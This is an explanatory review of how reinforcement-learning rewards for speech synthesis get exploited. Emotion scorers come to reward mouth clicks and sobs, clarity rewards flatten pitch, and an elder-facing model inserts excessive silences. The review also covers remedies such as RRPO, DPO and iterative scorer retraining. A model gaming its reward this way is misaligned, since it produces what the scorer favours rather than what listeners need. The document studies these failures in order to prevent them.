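Developers of synthetic speech use emotion classifiers as rewards, and a model can learn to score well on these by producing odd sounds rather than by expressing the emotion. Developers often reward clear pronunciation too, which can make a voice monotonous.

Many current text-to-speech systems contain a language model. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) describes how such a system works. A tokeniser turns recorded speech into a sequence of tokens, each standing for a short stretch of sound, and the language model learns to predict these tokens from the text. A flow-matching model, closely related to a diffusion model, and a vocoder then turn the tokens into audio.

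Prosody is the melody and timing of speech, including pitch, rhythm, stress and pauses. A pitch contour shows how the pitch of the voice rises and falls over an utterance. To measure clarity, developers have a speech recogniser transcribe the audio and compare the result with the original text. The character error rate (CER) is

$$\mathrm{CER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra characters, and $N$ is the length of the original text. It can exceed 100% if the transcript has many extra characters. It also takes almost no account of prosody, since "you're leaving" has the same letters whether the speaker says it as a statement or a question.

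### Rewarding recognisable emotion

Liu, Sisman and Li (2021) describe their work in *Reinforcement Learning for Emotional Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Improved Emotion Discriminability* as the first use of reinforcement learning for emotional speech. Their reward was the share of 20 sampled outputs for which an emotion recogniser gave the requested emotion a probability above 0.5. They warned that a system trained only on this reward might find an unexpected way to score highly without sounding natural. They therefore trained their system by imitation first, then alternated between the reward and the imitation loss.

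The recogniser identified the requested emotion in 82.8% of the new system's outputs, compared with 73.8% and 78.2% for two rival systems. Fifteen listeners also preferred the new system's emotional expression. Neither result rules out the problem Liu and colleagues warned about, because the recogniser seems to be the one that supplied the reward, and the listeners judged emotion rather than naturalness.

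Gao and colleagues, at Alibaba, replaced this trial and error with a more direct method called differentiable reward optimisation, or DiffRO. It sends a gradient from the scorer back to the language model. Normally this is impossible, because choosing a token is an all-or-nothing step. DiffRO uses a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which adds a random number $g_k$ to the log-probability of each possible token $k$ and computes a weight:

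$$w_k=\frac{e^{(\log p_k+g_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\log p_j+g_j)/\tau}}$$

The scorer receives the token with the largest weight, which amounts to a random draw from the model's probabilities, but the program computes the gradient from the smooth weights. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the largest weight dominates. This gradient shows how changing each token would change the score, whereas GRPO has only one number for a whole utterance.

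The scorer takes tokens as input rather than finished audio. Gao and colleagues trained it on more than 13,000 hours of speech to transcribe words and to predict emotion, sound quality, age and gender. The emotion reward is the scorer's log-probability for the requested emotion.

After the speech model was trained, the emotion2vec classifier recognised sadness in 76% of its sad Chinese samples, up from 52%, and anger in 84% of its angry ones, up from 76%. However, emotion2vec had also labelled the emotions in the scorer's training data, so it may well share the scorer's mistakes. The speech model also learned to add laughter, sobs and breaths, which could make the speech more moving or could be stock cues like the lightning in Emotion-Director's angry pictures. Gao and colleagues report no listening test.

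Another of their experiments shows that the tokens' score can differ from the quality of the sound. They trained the model to produce speech with a quality rating of 2 out of 5. The scorer gave the tokens 2.20, but a separate predictor gave the finished audio 3.77, almost the same as the 3.84 it gave the original model's audio. Gao and colleagues explain that the flow-matching model and vocoder, which had learned from clean speech, removed much of the noise.

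### Clicks and harsh consonants

This clean-up does not remove every artefact. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included the developers of DiffRO, reports that training DiffRO on emotion produced unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t". The scorer gave this speech a higher reward even though its naturalness and pronunciation got worse. Angry people often pronounce consonants harder, so the scorer may have learned to treat a sharp burst as a sign of emotion. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation or report how often the artefacts occurred.

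Wang and colleagues' remedy, robust reward policy optimisation (RRPO), keeps DiffRO but first fine-tunes the scorer on 10,000 Mandarin recordings of one man, which people labelled as angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. The fine-tuning combines three techniques under the name hybrid regularisation.

Label smoothing makes the scorer less confident. Normally, the training target for an angry recording is 100% anger. With a smoothing strength of 0.1 and five emotions, the target becomes

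$$0.9\times1+\frac{0.1}{5}=0.92$$

for anger and 0.02 for each of the others. According to the paper's formula, the reward uses these smoothed targets too. If so, it is highest when the scorer gives the requested emotion a probability of 92%, and a click that pushed this to 99% would lower the reward.

Energy-adaptive mixup overlays part of one recording on another, for example a piece of sad speech on an angry sentence. The loss then combines both labels:

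$$(1-\lambda)\,L(\text{angry})+\lambda\,L(\text{sad})$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on the length and loudness of the added piece. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the scorer should learn to output roughly 80% angry and 20% sad. This discourages sudden jumps in the score. It may also teach the scorer to give very short sounds only a small effect, which would help against clicks.

Adversarial training looks for the small change that would mislead the scorer most. It applies this change to the scorer's internal representation of a recording, in the direction

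$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|}$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change. The scorer then has to give the right answer despite it. The change may not correspond to any sound that the speech model could make, so this protects against artefacts only indirectly.

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences from each system on a scale from 1 to 5:

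| Training | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2, the base model | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

DiffRO was rated higher than ordinary fine-tuning for emotion but 0.11 points lower for naturalness. Wang and colleagues call that drop substantial, but it is only about 1.5 standard errors if the ratings are independent. RRPO's advantage over DiffRO in naturalness is clearer, at 0.20 points or about 2.5 standard errors. The artefacts were therefore probably real, but they did not severely degrade the average recording.

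It is less clear that the regularisation fixed them. The scorer's accuracy on ESD, a collection of emotional speech, rose from 64.4% to 81.7%, but the lower figure is from before any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues didn't test a scorer fine-tuned on the same 10,000 recordings without the three techniques. The human labels alone may have helped a lot, particularly since the scorer learned from the same voice that the speech model was imitating.

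Accuracy on ordinary recordings is also an indirect measure of resistance to exploitation. Splicing mouth clicks into natural recordings would adapt the test suggested earlier for saturation to this case.

### How far a repaired scorer can be trusted

Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, tested sound quality predictors more directly. They trained a program to raise a predictor's score by slightly altering the compressed form of a recording. They counted an attempt as a success if the score rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure got worse. Success rates ranged from 6% of recordings for UTMOS to 90% for NISQA, which developers often use as a reward.

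They then fine-tuned one predictor, SSL-MOS, to score the successful alterations lower. After two rounds, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell from 23% to 2%, but the rate for attacks through a different compression system rose from 7% to 14%. Attacks that used the predictor's gradient to alter the sound wave directly succeeded almost every time, both before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned predictor also matched human ratings less closely on unfamiliar recordings, with the correlation falling from 0.73 to 0.68.

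These results come from quality predictors, and Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test. The results are still a reason for caution about RRPO, because DiffRO also follows the scorer's gradient. DiffRO can only choose among speech tokens, so it can't make most of the changes that an attack on the sound wave can. But a scorer that no longer rewards clicks could have other weaknesses that a model would learn to exploit with longer training.

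One response is to keep repairing the scorer as the speech model changes. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) sought to generate Cantonese speech that suits older listeners. Their scorer learned to prefer recordings of healthcare professionals speaking as they would to older people. The professionals spoke slowly, and GRPO exaggerated this. The model's recordings averaged 27.6 seconds, including 11.5 seconds of silence, compared with 19.3 and 5.4 seconds for the professionals. Eight listeners aged 66 to 83 gave this speech 2.70 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the model's speech before GRPO.

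Han and colleagues then added the model's own outputs to the scorer's training data, ranked below the professionals' recordings, and repeated the process five times. The pauses returned to nearly normal length and the rating to 3.54, without anyone having to specify slowness as the problem. This only undid the earlier damage, but the rating rose to 3.78 after a further stage, which also used 5,000 new sentences.

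Another objection to RRPO is that a better emotion scorer still doesn't ensure that the model says the right words. *HPRO* (Nie, Xing and colleagues, 2026) divides the speech tokens into one stream for content and another for style, and rewards each separately. Removing the content rewards raised the share of wrong words from 4.0% to 13.6%.

Training on a quality reward doesn't necessarily make speech sound better to listeners either. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026) studies models that clean up noisy recordings. Training on the quality predictor DNSMOS alone lowered the listener rating from 1476 to 1335, on a scale like Arena's, while training on DNSMOS, UTMOS and word accuracy together raised it to 1571.

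### Clear words in a flat voice

Rewarding only clarity causes a different failure, flat pitch. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean speech model for call centres. Before reward training, they fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman's side of customer calls.

They used GRPO with a reward made of two parts, each between 0 and 1. $U_c$ rises as the character error rate falls, and $U_\ell$ rises as the speech fits the text better according to a likelihood measure. The reward is their weighted harmonic mean:

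$$R=\frac{1}{0.6/U_c+0.4/U_\ell}$$

Suppose a lively reading scores 0.90 and 0.50, for a reward of 0.68, and a flat one scores 0.92 and 0.60, for a reward of 0.76. GRPO would encourage the flat reading, since the formula does not reward expression. Flat speech might well be easier for a recogniser, because each word sounds more like its average pronunciation.

The trained model did have a narrower range of pitch. Shin and colleagues evaluated the model by collecting 596 votes from 27 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow. The test used 50 sentences from real calls.

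| Model | Character error rate, % | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO for clarity | 2.20 | 754 |
| GRPO for clarity and speaker similarity | 42.63 | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |

The model trained with GRPO for clarity had the fewest errors and the lowest rating. On the usual 400-point scale, the original model would win about 91% of comparisons with it. The 0.7-point reduction in the error rate was far too small to justify the lower rating, because the intended property was natural speech.

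Shin and colleagues next added a reward for similarity to the target speaker's voice, hoping to restore some expression. Similarity rose, but many utterances failed to end because the model kept producing sound after reading the text, which helps explain the error rate of 42.63%. Shin and colleagues suspect partial reward hacking, but the reward should have penalised those extra sounds through $U_c$, so unstable training may be a better explanation. Listeners still rated this model higher than the monotonous one.

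*Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same flattening in Mandarin drama. Training only to reduce character errors lowered the error rate from 3.3% to 0.8%, but the rating for acting style fell from 3.18 to 2.33 out of 5.

Ren and colleagues also built an automatic reward for style. A speech model is given the generated line and then predicts an actor's real recording of the same line. The real recording is easier to predict if the styles match. Used alone, this reward led to repetitive sounds at the ends of utterances and an error rate of 61%. They therefore combined it with a penalty for errors, and set the whole reward to zero if more than 20% of the characters were wrong. The style rating rose to 3.58, with an error rate of 1.1%.

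So a clarity reward doesn't have to flatten speech if another part of the reward favours expression. This weakens Shin and colleagues' argument that prosody can't be rewarded automatically, although the method needs a real recording of every training line.

### Going back to human comparisons

Shin and colleagues' own remedy was DPO. In each of three rounds, the current model generated recordings, people chose the better one in each of 200 pairs, and the model trained on those choices. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so the total distance from the original model had no fixed limit.

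They write that DPO restored natural prosody, but DPO started from the model before reward training, so it avoided the collapse rather than repairing it. Of the three DPO rounds, only the second was rated higher than the starting model. Its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. With roughly 130 votes per system, a lead this size could easily be chance, especially since it is the best of three results. The safest conclusion is that DPO on a few hundred pairs kept the voice natural, whereas GRPO with a clarity reward did not.

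It also raised the error rate, which doubled from 2.90% to 5.80% in the first round and was still 3.30% after the third. Listeners in the final test judged pitch and flow. If those who chose the training pairs did the same, a lively recording with a mispronounced word could beat a correct but duller one. Training could then make the model more expressive but less accurate. An error check on the chosen recordings, similar to the limit that Ren and colleagues used, might prevent this.

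RRPO needed 10,000 labelled recordings, but after that the scorer could rate any number of new outputs without further human work. DPO needed only 600 comparisons and used no scorer that could wrongly reward clicks. But Shin and colleagues collected new comparisons for every round, because recordings from older models contain only those models' faults. If round 2 had introduced a new artefact, people would have had to listen to recordings from that round to catch it.

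Models can also exploit both methods. RRPO rewards whatever its scorer rates as emotional, perhaps a sob in every sad sentence. DPO can exaggerate any trait listeners prefer when comparing two short recordings, such as extra energy, even if it would become tiring over a long call. Neither study tested long recordings.

### Rewarding emphasis

A narrower option is to reward one part of prosody that a machine can check. *EmphTTS* (Li, Rech and colleagues, 2026) did this for emphasis, so that a user can mark "Tuesday" in "your appointment is on Tuesday" and hear that word stressed. The system generates the whole utterance at once and requires its length in advance. GRPO trained only the part that sets this length, and the rest of the speech model stayed fixed.

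For each sentence, the program tries 16 lengths and scores the resulting recordings. The reward combines word accuracy, speaker similarity and a measure of whether the emphasis falls on the right words. This measure averages the accuracy on words marked for emphasis with the accuracy on unmarked words, so a flat voice no longer gets a high score for emphasis. If one word in ten should be stressed and the model stresses none, ordinary accuracy would be 90%, but the balanced measure gives 50%.

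The system's F1 score on a separate emphasis detector rose from 0.67 before GRPO to 0.75 after it. Slowing all speech by a fixed amount, without the length predictor, gave 0.71, so slower speech alone did not explain the full gain. People preferred the emphasis after GRPO in 43.7% of comparisons, preferred the emphasis before it in 30.0%, and had no preference in the rest.

EmphTTS compares less favourably with a simpler version, the fine-tuned speech model without any length predictor. That model scored 0.70, and listeners showed no significant preference between it and EmphTTS (32.5% against 35.5%). Part of the improvement from GRPO came from repairing a mismatch that the length predictor had introduced. Li and colleagues didn't measure pitch range, so it isn't known whether the voice became livelier overall.

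Training only the part of the system that sets length makes exploitation harder, since that part can't directly add a click or a sob. It could still choose lengths that exaggerate the stressed words. The trained system's F1 score was higher than the 0.60 for the reference recordings, which were synthetic but which people had checked. That might be a sign of exaggeration, but listeners also preferred EmphTTS to those recordings, by 53.7% to 36.0%, so any exaggeration evidently didn't bother them.

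### Preferences during denoising

Some speech systems use diffusion to make a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a sound over time. *Emotion-Aligned Generation in Diffusion Text to Speech Models via Preference-Guided Optimization* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains such a system with a method called EASPO. It works much like SPO for images, except that the scorer picks the best and worst of the four continuations by how well they fit the requested emotion.

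The loss differs from ordinary DPO. Let $\Delta\rho$ be how much more strongly the trained model favours the better continuation than the base model does, measured as a difference in log-probability, and let $\Delta R$ be the difference in score. The loss is

$$(\beta\,\Delta\rho-\Delta R)^2$$

If the scores differ by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the loss is smallest when $\Delta\rho=0.2$. The trained model should then favour the higher-scoring continuation about 1.22 times as strongly as the base model does. The ideal model under a KL penalty has the same relation between reward and probability. Exceeding this target increases the loss, which limits how far each preference pushes the model, but a sound that the scorer overrates still becomes more common.

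The scorer learned its preferences from emotion labels on recordings, not from listeners, by treating a recording with the requested emotion as better than one with another emotion. It then stayed fixed while the generative model was trained. It could therefore have the kind of weakness that DiffRO exploited.

The listening test showed no sign of this. Twenty people rated EASPO 4.28 out of 5 for emotion and 3.94 for naturalness, while the best rivals got 3.79 and 3.63. Listeners didn't compare it with other ways of training the same model, so the test doesn't show how much the step-by-step preferences contributed. With eight continuations instead of four, UTMOS's quality estimate fell from 4.47 to 4.27, which the researchers attribute to artefacts. Choosing the best of a larger group selects more strongly for whatever the scorer overrates, so mild exploitation is a possible cause.

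The same researchers later dropped the scorer. In *Emo-BPO* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2026), they use recordings of the same text in different emotions to train two versions of the denoising network, one on the requested emotion and one on a competing emotion. During generation, they exaggerate the difference between the two noise estimates:

$$\epsilon=(1+\omega)\,\epsilon_{\text{target}}-\omega\,\epsilon_{\text{other}}$$

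The strength $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears, so the final steps double the difference. Thirty listeners identified the intended emotion 79% of the time, compared with 68% for CosyVoice 2, and rated the speech as more natural.

There is no reward here to exploit, but the subtraction exaggerates every difference between the two sets of recordings. If the actors always shouted when angry, the system would tend to shout too, even where the text called for quiet anger. Shi and colleagues tested whether listeners recognised the emotion but did not test whether it suited the sentence.
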